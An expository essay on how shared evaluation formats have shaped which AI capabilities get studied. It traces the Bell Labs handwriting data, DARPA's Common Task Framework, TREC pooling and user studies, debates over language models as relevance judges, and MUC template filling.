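# How Shared Evaluation Formats Steer Which AI Capabilities Get Tracked

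## What a shared evaluation format is, and how it might steer research

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems by giving them the same test. An evaluation format is the fixed form of that test, and it has three parts: what a system receives as input, what it must return as output, and the rule that turns the output into a score. In a spelling bee, for example, the contestant hears a word and says its letters, and one wrong letter ends the turn. The organisers can change every word on the list without changing the format. Many research groups adopt the same format so that they can compare their results. Sharing a format may also lead them to favour problems it can score over problems it can't. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is, and some of the history suggests that the influence runs the other way.

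People often confuse "format" with several related terms. A dataset is a collection of test items, and an answer key holds the reference answers or judgments for them. A metric is the scoring rule, such as the percentage of answers that match the key, and many formats can use the same metric. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as one or more datasets together with a metric, which a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. By this definition, a dataset that no community uses is not a benchmark, however good it is. A shared task is an organised evaluation in which many groups test their systems on the same task and data and compare results. A harness is software that feeds the items to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. If the system being tested is an agent, another program,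 called a scaffold, lets the model act by giving it tools, memory and repeated steps.

A little notation shows which part is which. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write a system's error on a benchmark of n items as an average:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one test item, yᵢ is its entry in the answer key, f(xᵢ) is the system's output, and ℓ measures how far the output is from the key. The dataset supplies the pairs of x and y, while the format determines which kinds of inputs and outputs are allowed and what ℓ counts as a miss. The average is a fair estimate of how the system would do on new items of the same kind if the system has not learned from the test items, the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures, is a separate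 matter.

Some evaluations score a system with two numbers. Suppose a search system returns ten documents, six of them relevant, from a collection that holds fifteen relevant documents. Its precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, is 6/10. Its recall, the share of relevant documents that were returned, is 6/15. Raising one can lower the other, since a system that returns the whole collection has perfect recall but very low precision. Measuring recall also requires a more complete answer key, which has to include the nine relevant documents that the system missed.

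### One ability in three formats

Take the ability to answer a factual question, and take one question: which gas makes up most of the air?

In a multiple-choice test, the system receives a question with four options and returns a letter. A program checks the letter against the key at almost no cost, and two laboratories that run the test the same way will agree on every mark. But guessing raises scores. A system that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score about 70% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25). The score also doesn't show whether a system could have produced the right answer unprompted or could only recognise it among the options.

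Free-text questions have no answer options, so the scoring rule has to handle answers like "nitrogen", "N₂" and "mostly nitrogen, about 78%". A strict comparison with the key accepts only the first. A human grader would accept all three, but costs more and will sometimes disagree with other graders.

Conversation is even harder to evaluate in a shared format. Suppose a person asks what gas we mostly breathe, is told "nitrogen", and objects that it must be oxygen. The system then either explains its answer or gives way. Because the person's second turn depends on the system's first reply, the input differs slightly from one system to the next. Organisers can script the person's turns, which makes the exchange less like a conversation, or they can recruit many people and average over them, which is slow and expensive. It also isn't obvious whether they should score, for example, the correctness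 of the last reply or what the person believes afterwards.

Multiple choice does best here on comparability, meaning that scores differ because the systems differ, not because the test was run differently. It also has a large blind spot, meaning a capability or failure that a format cannot register however well the test is run. For example, a system that gives in to every mistaken user can get full marks if nobody argues with it during the test. Formats also become less useful over time through saturation, when the best systems score so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates them. Accuracy on MNIST, a well-known set of images of handwritten digits, has reached about 99.87%, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note.

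### How shared testing became normal

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins its history of shared evaluation with handwriting recognition. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, several American laboratories had methods for reading hand-printed characters, but only their inventors had evaluated them. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, built a scanner, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. They then tested other people's methods on these characters. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it scored 19.6% on the Bell Labs characters. The handwriting was different as well, so the gap doesn't prove that the first figure was inflated. When methods were tested on separate data, nobody could tell how much of a score was due to the method.

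Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone for the cost of copying and shipping. Bledsoe trained a system on data from 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, probably the first recorded case of holding back part of a dataset for testing. Highleyman acknowledged that the data had become a standard by accident and that a proper one ought to be more complete, but laboratories still used it.

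In speech and translation research, shared testing came out of a funding crisis. John Pierce of Bell Labs attacked both fields in the 1960s, first in the ALPAC report on machine translation and then in a 1969 letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". In a line that Orr and Kang quote, Pierce wrote that researchers behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, blames these criticisms for the funding winter that followed. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that evaluation "was not a thing" for a graduate student in the late 1970s. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, revived funding by building programmes around evaluation. Church thinks no other kind of programme could have won funding then, at least in America. Church was writing a tribute to Wayne,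 which may have biased this account, but nothing in the other accounts contradicts it.

The arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework. Raji and colleagues give Fred Jelinek of IBM much of the credit for it, alongside Wayne. They list its elements: public training data with the right answers attached, enrolled competitors who all try to learn the same prediction rule from that data, and a referee who scores their submissions. DARPA's referee was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body. Its goals, as Pallett lists them in *NIST-DARPA Interagency Agreement*, included coordinating the design of the speech and language data and designing the tests.

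This let DARPA's programme managers check whether work was on track without relying on the engineers' word. The abstract of a 2011 talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) dates the practice to 1987 and describes it as initially an attempt to insure against fraud. Some agencies remained unimpressed and told Wayne's side that nobody can turn water into gasoline, no matter what they measure, while some researchers complained that the practice was like being back in first grade.

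By most accounts, researchers came to accept the format because it helped them too. They had the data and the scoring rule, so they could change one thing, run the test, and keep the change if the score improved. They could now get results every hour instead of twice a year. Raji and colleagues observe that breakthroughs stayed rare, but researchers could see small gains add up. Some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA money, and the data was a large part of the attraction. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Linguistic Data Consortium started in 1992 because a shortage of shareable data was holding the field back. In the same year, DARPA and NIST launched TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations.

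### Four ways a format could steer a field

This suggests four ways that formats could have changed what people worked on, but it does not show that they did. Each implies something one can look for in a particular case.

A shared format can steer research by reducing the work needed to take up a new problem. Without one, researchers have to decide what counts as solving the problem, collect data, write scoring code, and persuade other people that the result means something. The AAAS abstract suggests that lower barriers to entry may be among the most important effects of common tasks. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *More than Marketing?* and concluded that in research the mere existence of a benchmark can make a subfield grow. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural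 language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They heard that shared software had widened what a group could attempt, but had also made whatever the software did not cover harder by comparison. That finding is about programming tools. If formats work the same way, newcomers should move into a topic soon after its format appears, and neighbouring topics without one should start to look harder to study.

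A format may also determine what counts as a result. Researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said that benchmark gains were the only findings reviewers accepted without further argument. The older ones remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which came with no promised deliverables, and one said that Anthony Tether, who took over the agency in 2001, made yearly metrics a condition of funding. These recollections come from people who stayed in the field and did well in it, nearly all at Western institutions. They are decent evidence of how researchers experienced the incentives. To show that the incentives changed what researchers worked on, one would want to find cases where the lack of a score led them to drop work they thought was better.

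A format can include an ability only if someone can write down the input, the output and the scoring rule precisely enough that every laboratory gives the same answer the same mark. Many useful abilities are hard to specify this way. NIST's *SDR Evaluation Approach*, a procedure for testing search over recorded speech, starts from a "realish but doable" task, and requiring the task to be doable rules out many others.

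The Netflix Prize shows that a shared evaluation format can omit factors that matter in practice. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that beat its own film recommender by 10% at predicting customers' star ratings. A team won in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort, which the contest's score did not measure. According to Orr and Kang, Netflix was by then also streaming films and cared more about what people watched than how they would rate it. Practitioners similarly told Hardy and colleagues that benchmarks were mostly good enough for tracking research but often inadequate for decisions about products or policy. If this kind of selection steers a field, abilities that the format omits should attract less work than their usefulness would suggest.

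Fourth, a shared format might favour some methods over others. Mark Liberman, a linguist and a co-author of Church's, has argued that when every program is scored on interpreting the same ambiguous evidence, resolving ambiguity becomes a sort of gambling game, which rewards statistics; the argument is recorded in a reader's notes on *Emerging trends*. Statistical methods benefit from as much training data as possible, which makes shared data even more valuable. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise hold that DARPA's framework helped the shift from symbolic AI, with its hand-written rules, towards machine learning. A stronger version of this idea is that benchmarking produced a monoculture.

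It is hard to predict which methods will gain, though. Church and Liberman (2021) write in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that shared benchmarks have been "good for deep nets", the many-layered neural networks behind current AI, because people had earlier lacked a way to check whether the idea worked. Some researchers in the study by Gururaja and colleagues blame the same benchmark culture for the neglect of neural networks until 2011, saying that funders passed over ideas that did not score well immediately. Both could be true, because benchmarks favor whatever scores well at the time, and neural networks scored poorly for some years before they scored well.

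### Or the format follows the field

In each of these accounts, causation can also run the other way. A funder that already wants speech recognition will pay for a speech test. A problem that has just come within technical reach will attract researchers and test-makers at about the same time, so the format will appear as the field grows without having caused any of the growth.

Church and Liberman worked in the field during the 1990s, and their memory of the decade fits this version fairly well. They recall that researchers had been struggling with problems that were too hard. As data became available, researchers pragmatically turned to simpler tasks they could solve, such as labelling each word with its part of speech. Faster hardware helped later. The researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed disagreed about where benchmarks came from. Some thought they arrived with methods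 from statistics and machine learning. Others thought the field adopted them because it had grown too large to rely on word of mouth. In 1980, 715 people published at its main venues, few enough that everybody knew everybody. By 2022, the number had grown to 17,829.

DARPA's programmes are weak evidence on whether the evaluation format or the funding steered research. The money, data, task and evaluator all arrived together, so either could explain a surge in speech research after 1987. Some laboratories joined without funding, which is slight evidence that the format mattered, although they may have hoped for funding later.

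If the numbers of papers and new researchers were already growing before a format came out, the format didn't start that growth. Growth that begins afterwards is only weak evidence that the format caused it, since a sensible organiser launches a test when interest is about to rise. Comparing two topics of similar appeal and readiness, only one of which got a format, gives better evidence. A change in the scoring rule gives even better evidence if the task, funding and hardware stay the same. If researchers then switch methods, the new rule is very likely the reason.

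Accidental design choices are useful for the same reason. Every format contains choices that somebody made for convenience, as Highleyman did. Neither a sponsor's priorities nor the state of the technology gives researchers a reason to care about those choices for their own sake, so if a field organises its work around them, the format is steering research to some extent. It probably isn't if researchers treat the choices as a nuisance and keep working on the underlying problem, including the parts that aren't scored.

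## TREC and search evaluation without the searcher

In the early 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, compared four ways of indexing a library. Experts in each system indexed the same aeronautics papers, then used their indexes to search for particular papers. Three systems did about equally well, and the fourth did worse until its staff rearranged the index cards, after which it did best. Critics complained that the comparison measured the experts' skill at turning questions into index terms as much as the quality of the indexes.

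For a second experiment Cleverdon left the questions in ordinary English and asked outside judges which papers were relevant to each one. Cranfield later released the materials: 1,398 abstracts, 225 questions and the judgments that link them. Researchers call this kind of package a test collection. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, writes it as

C = {D, S, R}

where D is the set of documents, S is the set of search needs, and R is the answer key, which maps each need to its relevant documents. A system takes a need from S, ranks the documents in D, and gets a score for how well its ranking agrees with R. Nobody has to sit at a keyboard.

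Soboroff lists some large simplifications that the format depends on. The documents and the needs stay fixed. A document counts as relevant if it is on the topic, regardless of what the searcher has already read. Each need gets one query and one ranked list, and one judge's opinions stand in for everybody's. The format leaves out people who learn something from their first search and ask a better question the second time.

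### Pooling

TREC, which began in 1992, kept Cleverdon's format but used it on a much larger scale. Its first collection held about 750,000 documents. Judging all of them for 50 questions would take 37.5 million decisions, or roughly 150 years of full-time work at half a minute each. TREC instead used pooling, which Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in 1975. Each participating system returns a ranked list of documents for each question, or "topic". NIST merges the top of every list, typically the first 100 documents, and the person who wrote the topic judges the merged set. The scoring software treats every other document as irrelevant.

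Suppose system A returns documents d1, d2 and d3, and system B returns d2, d4 and d5. The pool is d1 to d5. The judge finds d1, d2 and d4 relevant, so A and B each have a precision of 2/3. A year later somebody builds system D, which returns d2, d7 and d8. All three are relevant, but nobody has judged d7 or d8, so D's measured precision is 1/3 instead of 1, and it ranks below A and B. A's recall is also overstated. It is measured as 2/3, but at least five documents are relevant, so it is at most 2/5.

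How often this happens depends on what the first systems missed. Voorhees's *What Gets Measured Gets Done* describes a check that goes back to a 1998 study by Justin Zobel. Researchers delete from the answer key every relevant document that only one team found, then score that team again as if it were a newcomer. In TREC's main collections of the 1990s, the scores hardly changed.

The collection from 1999, known as TREC-8, has passed a harder test. It has about 525,000 documents, mostly news stories, and its judges assessed 86,830 documents from 71 sets of results. In 2021 Voorhees and two colleagues ran five newer programs on it, three of them built on neural networks that did not exist in 1999. Assessors then judged another 3,842 documents that these programs and some unpooled older ones had ranked highly, and found 158 new relevant ones. To see whether this changed the order of the systems,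 the researchers used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The rankings produced with the old and new answer keys had a tau of 0.9933, so they agreed on the order of nearly every pair.

Larger collections have caused problems for TREC's relevance judgments. In a large collection, many relevant documents contain the topic's own words, and these can fill a pool of fixed depth. Voorhees and colleagues found this bias in the 2005 Robust track. It penalises systems that find relevant documents in other ways. In 2017 TREC tried to save money by using an algorithm to choose which documents to judge next, favouring those returned by systems that had been finding relevant ones. The resulting collection was less reusable than its builders had hoped,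 mainly because it had too few judgments. In 2021 the Deep Learning track searched a collection 3.7 times as large as the year before. For 40 of its 57 topics, more than half of the judged documents were relevant, which suggests that many more relevant documents were never found. Systems could also fill their top ten results with relevant documents so easily that the scores saturated.

Pools have been reliable when many different systems contributed documents to them and the judges could assess most of the relevant ones. Later users of the collection can't fix a pool that failed to meet either condition.

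### What the format gave the field

Before TREC, the largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, according to the NIST-commissioned *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). Companies with real databases had little reason to trust results from collections that small. After TREC began in 1992, any group that could index the documents could compare its system with the best in the world, and most participants did so without government funding. Groups that never took part could still download the topics and judgments. Of the 93 American search researchers who answered the study's survey, 91 had used a TREC collection, and 44 had used one for a task that TREC never ran.

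Fixed collections also let researchers measure progress. Three researchers working on SMART, a search system from Cornell University, ran each year's version on the 1992 collection and found that results improved by 20% to 25% a year on average. They were testing their own system on data they knew well, so some of the improvement may have come from tuning it to that data.

TREC cost about $29 million between 1991 and 2009, in 2009 dollars. Rowe and colleagues estimate that every dollar spent produced between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits to researchers. They asked researchers what TREC's resources were worth to them, and those who had built careers on the resources probably gave generous answers. The respondents also credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, which is an educated guess at best. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, praised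 TREC for reviving search research but told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search had faded from the early 2000s, when the web outgrew its collections.

Organisers have to decide which problems deserve spending on this scale, and the community's attention, before anyone knows how the work will turn out. A shared task needs a proposal more than a year before its first results, and it usually has to run for several years before the lessons of one round can improve the next. A company with an urgent problem, or a doctoral student with an unusual one and three years to solve it, can't easily wait that long.

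In 1994 TREC began adding tracks, side competitions on narrower problems, which offer some evidence of how a new format affects research. The question-answering track started in 1999, and Voorhees lists "enormous growth" in the question-answering community among its results. Interest was probably rising anyway, since the web service Ask Jeeves was already inviting people to type in questions. Another track shows that a new format was not enough to draw researchers to a method they doubted. It tested whether analysing the grammar and meaning of text improved search, and it never caught on. Sparck Jones (2000) explains in *Further reflections on TREC* that few teams had the necessary software and that considerable evidence suggested the analysis wouldn't help.

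### The search loop

Sparck Jones was a sympathetic critic of TREC. She had helped to invent pooling, had been on teams that competed in TREC, and sat on its programme committee for much of its life. But she worried that nearly all of TREC had lost contact with people trying to find things. In *Meta-reflections on TREC* (2005), she argued more sharply that TREC had reduced all of information management to the "search loop", in which a request goes in, documents come out and somebody judges them. The format did not record why people wanted the documents, how often they searched, or where else they could look.

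She also gave the case for omitting this. Whatever else a search system does, it should put relevant documents ahead of irrelevant ones, and a system that does this well should help almost anyone. The rest of what matters to the searcher happens before the request or after the documents arrive. She even thought the web had made this view more reasonable. Users typed two or three words and soon left for other sites, so search engines didn't know much about them either.

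Her second criticism was that TREC could not compare two ways of searching. Services such as Chemical Abstracts relied on controlled languages, fixed lists of subject terms that professional indexers assigned to each document. Trained searchers then combined the terms with AND, OR and NOT. Research groups had argued since the 1950s that ordinary words, weighted by statistics, would work as well. TREC could not settle the argument, although it seemed the ideal place to do so. Its collections mixed so many subjects that no controlled language covered them adequately, and the owners of large scientific databases were reluctant to share them. Also, a search with AND and OR traditionally returns an unordered set of documents, while TREC's main measures assess how well documents are ranked.

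TREC's results therefore supported the statistical approach without testing it against its oldest rival, controlled languages, on the kind of material where those languages were used. Sparck Jones wrote that a large-scale comparison was still impossible after nearly half a century. TREC's format clearly left out a question that researchers cared about, partly because of which documents were available. The omission is weaker evidence that TREC steered the field away from controlled languages, because the commercial services kept using them and search researchers had favoured statistics long before 1992.

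TREC's experiments with web links may have gone wrong for a similar reason. Google ranked pages partly by the links that pointed to them. In TREC tests in 2000 and 2001, links helped with finding an organisation's home page but gave no special help with searches for documents on a topic. Sparck Jones suspected this was because TREC could only use part of the web, and cutting out a part removes many of the links. Researchers who relied on these tests alone might have given up on links, but the commercial search engines had the whole web and kept using them.

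To remedy this, she wanted TREC to evaluate search together with question answering, summarising and translation, as parts of one piece of work that a person was trying to finish. This was more ambitious than adding users to the existing test.

### Twenty-four searchers

If the search loop captures what matters, a system that scores better on a test collection should help people find more. Hersh, Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2000 in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* A "batch" evaluation is the Cranfield kind, in which software runs stored queries and scores the output.

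They first looked for the largest batch improvement they could get over TF*IDF, a standard formula that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in a document and rare in the collection. They compared TF*IDF with several newer formulas on 14 topics from earlier TREC rounds, using *Financial Times* articles. They measured average precision, which averages the precision at the rank of each relevant document. TF*IDF scored 0.2129, and the best alternative, a version of Okapi, scored 0.3850, an improvement of 81%.

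Next they recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students. Each person searched on six new topics, three with each formula, and had 20 minutes per topic. The screens looked identical for both formulas. Participants had to find as many different answers as possible to questions such as which countries import Cuban sugar, and save at least one document for each answer. The score was instance recall, the share of all known answers that the person's saved documents covered.

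Instance recall was 0.39 with Okapi and 0.33 with TF*IDF. This 18% improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.226). If the two formulas were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 23% of the time. All of the difference came from the Cuban sugar topic. It had only 16 relevant documents, far fewer than most of the others, so a lucky or unlucky search could change its score a lot.

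Perhaps Okapi wasn't much better on the new topics. Hersh and colleagues checked by rerunning the batch test, and Okapi's advantage shrank from 81% to 17.6%. They suggest this was because the new topics had about three times as many relevant documents, which gave the weaker formula more chances to find some.

| Topic | Batch change with Okapi | Difference for searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban sugar imports (414i) | +38.7% | Okapi ahead |
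| Declining birth rates (428i) | +318.5% | None |
| 431i | +21.3% | None |
| 408i | +6.8% | None |
| 438i | −25.8% | None |
| 446i | −56.6% | None |
| All six | +17.6% | +18.2%, not significant |

Hersh and colleagues conclude that batch and user experiments do not give the same results, but their data support a weaker claim. The overall gains were nearly identical, at 17.6% in the batch test and 18.2% for the searchers. With 24 people and six topics, the experiment can't distinguish an 18% benefit from none, so it doesn't show that the benefit disappeared. The results for individual topics are harder to reconcile with the Cranfield view. On the birth-rate topic, Okapi more than quadrupled average precision, but the searchers did no better. On two other topics, it lowered the batch score without hurting the searchers' results.

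A likely explanation is that people compensate for poor results by reading further down the list or trying a different query, neither of which a batch test measures. Searchers who opened more documents found more answers, but so did those whose searches had higher document recall. This suggests that the quantity TREC measured does matter to users, even if a better formula doesn't always increase it for them. Hersh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one kind of task on six topics, and they call for larger experiments.

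### Trying to bring users in

The 24 searchers were part of the Interactive Track, TREC's own attempt to include people. Its organisers wanted laboratories to be able to compare results, as in the rest of TREC, and in 1997 they tried a design for comparing systems across sites. They had given this up by the ninth TREC, in 2000. *The TREC-9 Interactive Track Report* (Hersh and Over, 2001) describes six groups that ran 12 system variants on a shared set of eight questions, with a design that supported comparisons only within each site.

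If librarians in Oregon do better with one system than students elsewhere do with another, the reason may be the system, the screen layout, the instructions or the people. A laboratory can handle this when comparing its own systems by having each person use both. But it can't send the same people to five other laboratories, and they would have learned the questions by the second visit anyway. More searchers would help, but detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many searches.

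Six groups is a small number for a programme that attracted around 80 teams the following year. One would expect this if a format draws people towards problems it can score cheaply, but also if user studies are expensive with or without TREC.

The Session Track, which ran from 2010 to 2014, tried recording users instead. Carterette, Clough and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Retrieval over Sessions* that volunteers, and later paid online workers, searched for assigned topics while software logged their queries, the results they saw and their clicks. Each competing system then ranked documents for the last query of a session, first without the session's history and then with it. The scores were comparable again because every system was given the same recorded sessions.

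Systems scored higher on average when they could use a session's queries, results and clicks, but the gain varied by year. Average nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top, rose from 0.18 to 0.23 in 2012 but barely changed in 2011. The effect also varied greatly between users. On one topic, using this history raised one group's score from 0.00 to 0.91 for one session and lowered it from 0.81 to 0.00 for another.

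But recorded users can't react to a new system. If a better first page of results would have led someone to ask a different second question, that question isn't in the log. NIST's assessors also judged the documents by topic, without seeing what the original users had done, so the score didn't show whether those users would have been satisfied.

Evidence on whether test-collection results carry over to practice is still mixed. Carterette and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Raman and others whose method worked on both a Session Track collection and a commercial search engine's private data. That is encouraging, although the private data was also a test collection. But the variation between sessions suggests that an average improvement may be a poor guide to any one person's results.

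### The case for leaving the searcher out

Ellen Voorhees, who ran TREC for many years with its founder Donna Harman, made the fullest defence of the format. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, the slides for a talk, she concedes much of what the critics say, including that judges disagree about relevance, that being on topic is not the same as being useful, and that no test collection can follow a searcher whose needs change. She replies that a test collection only has to show which of two systems is better, so an error matters only if it changes their order.

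Voorhees tested whether disagreement between judges changes how systems rank. Three people independently judged the documents for 48 topics from the 1995 TREC. Their judgments differed and so did the systems' scores, but the systems came out in almost the same order whichever judgments she used. This is a good answer to the objection that judges disagree, but not to the objection that a searcher might prefer a system that ranks second under all three sets of judgments. Voorhees also cautions that a score means nothing outside its own collection, so comparing one year's TREC score with the next year's is invalid.

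Her main argument for abstraction is about statistical power. Even in TREC's stripped-down format, the choice of topic affects scores more than the choice of system does. Real searchers add another large source of variation, so the same number of topics can detect only larger differences, and every trial costs more. For example, the experiment with searchers by Hersh and colleagues couldn't confirm an 18% improvement, which most search engineers would be very happy with.

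By 2006 Voorhees was telling advocates of user-centred evaluation that they underestimated what it would require. *Ellen Voorhees defends Cranfield*, a post on the blog The Noisy Channel, summarises the talk in which she said this. Its author, who sided with the critics, conceded that they had not produced a plausible task that anyone could evaluate efficiently. Voorhees made the argument again in 2009 at a workshop on human-computer interaction, in *I Come Not To Bury Cranfield, but to Praise It*. The Noisy Channel's *SIGIR 2010 Day 2 Keynote* (2010) attributed the disagreement to whether researchers see the effects of users as something to avoid or something to study.

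Leaving users out of a search evaluation can be reasonable when choosing between two weighting formulas, but not when designing a search screen. Voorhees also accepts a limit on abstraction. She writes that a good evaluation task must keep the important features of the real one, "or exercise is pointless". A test collection can't reveal which features those are, so somebody has to watch people search to find out.

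### Language models as judges

The format dropped the searcher in the 1960s but kept human judges to grade relevance. According to Soboroff, a typical TREC track needs about six contractors for two to four weeks. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a topic and a document and assign a relevance grade much faster and for far less money.

In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rejudge the results of a 2021 TREC track. Its judgments produced a ranking of the systems much like the one from human judges, with a tau of 0.86. The researchers still advised against replacing people, mainly because language models are not people and search exists to serve people. They also warned of circularity, since search systems increasingly contain the same models that would be judging them.

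A year later, Upadhyay and colleagues concluded the opposite, that automatic judgments could replace manual ones for ranking systems. They compared human judgments with those of UMBRELA, an automatic judge built on a language model, for 75 sets of results from a 2024 TREC track. The tau was 0.89, and it didn't rise when people helped the model.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute this, partly on the same data. They point out that weak systems are easy to tell apart, which raises the overall tau. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, which means that the human and automatic judges ranked about a quarter of the pairs of systems in opposite orders. Those are the pairs that matter to anyone claiming a new record. However, strong systems score close together, so a second human judge would probably also reverse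 some of these pairs, and people had judged only 27 topics. The 0.51 would be easier to interpret alongside the tau between two human judges.

Clarke and Dietz's other evidence is harder to dismiss. Clarke's team had entered a system designed to exploit an automatic judge by asking a language model which documents were relevant and ranking them accordingly. UMBRELA ranked it 5th, while the human judges ranked it 28th. Clarke and Dietz then used UMBRELA's own grades to reorder every system's results, simulating what would happen if every team did something similar. Human judges would have preferred the reordered lists, so the model was good at search, but it was no longer useful as a judge. It gave twelve systems scores above 0.95, while their scores from human judgments were between 0.68 and 0.72. Among the top five systems, tau fell to −0.40, which means the two kinds of judge disagreed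 about the order of seven of the ten pairs.

Soboroff argues more generally that no system can score higher than the answer key, because the key defines a perfect score. A system that finds relevant documents the key has missed loses marks for them, as system D did. If a language model writes the key, a better model will look worse than the one that wrote it. Human-written keys impose the same limit, but Soboroff accepts it because search systems are supposed to reach human performance.

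This shows that a key cannot give full credit to a system better than itself, but the key may still rank systems in the right order. Human judges make plenty of mistakes, and Voorhees found that the order holds despite them. The ranking is at risk when the systems and the key make the same mistakes, because the systems then get credit for their errors. That is much more likely when both rely on the same language model, as happened in the simulation. Soboroff allows for an exception when the judging model has information that the competing systems lack, such as human judgments on the same topics.

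Voorhees used a language model to redo about 80,000 of the TREC-8 judgments. The resulting system rankings agreed fairly well with the originals overall, with a tau of 0.88. But some manual runs, in which a person had helped with the searching, changed position drastically, and one fell 74 places out of 129. When most runs are automatic, good overall agreement can hide a judge's poor treatment of the few that involve a human searcher.

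Work since then has mostly narrowed the disagreement. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) notes that models are often more consistent with themselves than human judges are, and that they largely preserve the ranking of systems. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) points out that agreement in Upadhyay and colleagues' data was lower for comparisons of systems on individual topics, so the overall ranking is safer to use than the per-topic results. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) still describes two camps, one of which holds that model judgments should not fully replace human ones as the reference for evaluation. A possible compromise, which *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) sets as its eventual aim, is to have the model judge the documents it is confident about and send the rest to people. This would save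 money, but it wouldn't catch confident errors that the model shares with the systems it is judging.

How well automatic judges can replace human ones also depends on the metric. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found that its automatic judges overestimated relevance. They could still rank systems acceptably by measures that reward putting relevant documents near the top, such as nDCG@10, but not by plain precision or recall over the first ten results. For a group that can afford only one human judge, the study considers a model a reasonable substitute if the group uses only the first kind of measure.

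## MUC and ATIS, filling templates and answering flight queries

TREC tested whether a system could find the right documents. In the same years, DARPA funded two series of tests of language understanding. The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) tested programs that read reports, and the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) tests used spoken questions about flights. Understanding has no obvious output to score, so the organisers had to invent one. MUC scored filled-in templates, and ATIS scored the answers to database queries.

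### From messages to templates

MUC began in 1987 at a US Navy laboratory in San Diego that wanted better software for reading military messages. The first conference had no formal evaluation. Each group chose its own format for recording what a message contained, as Grishman and Sundheim recall in *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, so no one could compare the results. By the second conference, in 1989, the task had become template filling. A template is a form for one kind of event, with a slot for each fact the organisers want, such as who did it, when and where.

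| Conference | Texts | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| MUC-1 (1987) | Naval messages | Each group chose its own format |
| MUC-2 (1989) | Naval messages | 10 |
| MUC-3 (1991) | Reports of terrorism in Central and South America | 18 |
| MUC-4 (1992) | The same | 24 |
| MUC-5 (1993) | Business joint ventures; a second task on making electronic circuits | 47 for joint ventures |

Groups could attend the conference only if they entered a system. They received sample texts and instructions and built their programs. Shortly before the conference, they ran the programs, without further changes, on texts they had not seen. The organisers scored the results against templates filled in by hand.

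One MUC-3 text is a Colombian television report from April 1990. Three heavily armed men had forced a senator, Federico Estrada Vélez, out of a car in Medellín, and a group called the Extraditables had telephoned the media to claim responsibility. The answer key lists the incident type as kidnapping, the individual perpetrators as "three heavily armed men" and the organisation as the Extraditables, and the confidence slot records that the group claimed the act. The report adds that a week earlier the senator had rejected talks between the government and drug traffickers, and that the kidnappers promised to release him with a message for the government. Most readers would take these details as a clue to the motive, but the template has no slot for motives, so a system lost no points for ignoring them.

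MUC-2 also worked out the scoring, which adapts precision and recall from search. In its simplest form:

recall = slots filled correctly / slots filled in the key

precision = slots filled correctly / slots the system filled

Suppose the key has 20 filled slots, and a system fills 15 and gets 12 right. Its recall is 12/20, or 0.60, and its precision is 12/15, or 0.80. If it then guesses at the five slots it left empty and gets one right, recall rises and precision falls to 13/20, or 0.65. Both wrong and empty slots lower recall, but only wrong ones lower precision.

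Earlier MUC templates held one flat record per event, which was awkward when, for example, an attack had several victims, each with a name and an occupation. MUC-5 replaced the record with linked objects, one for the event and others for the participants and their activities. One article described a Japanese company's plan to make golf clubs in Taiwan. It gave two partners' shares as 75% and 15% and left the "remainder" to a third, so the system had to calculate that the third partner held 10%. The system also had to assign golf clubs the right two-digit code from a standard classification of industries. The instructions for the joint-venture task ran to more than 40 pages.

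### The organisers try to correct their own format

Most groups worked on MUC-5 for six months, and a few government contractors worked considerably longer. The best system reached 57% recall and 64% precision. Grishman and Sundheim thought this was impressive, but asked how many real applications could justify six months of work by one or more developers. Much of that work was also useless for other tasks, so they couldn't tell whether the technology needed for better understanding was improving.

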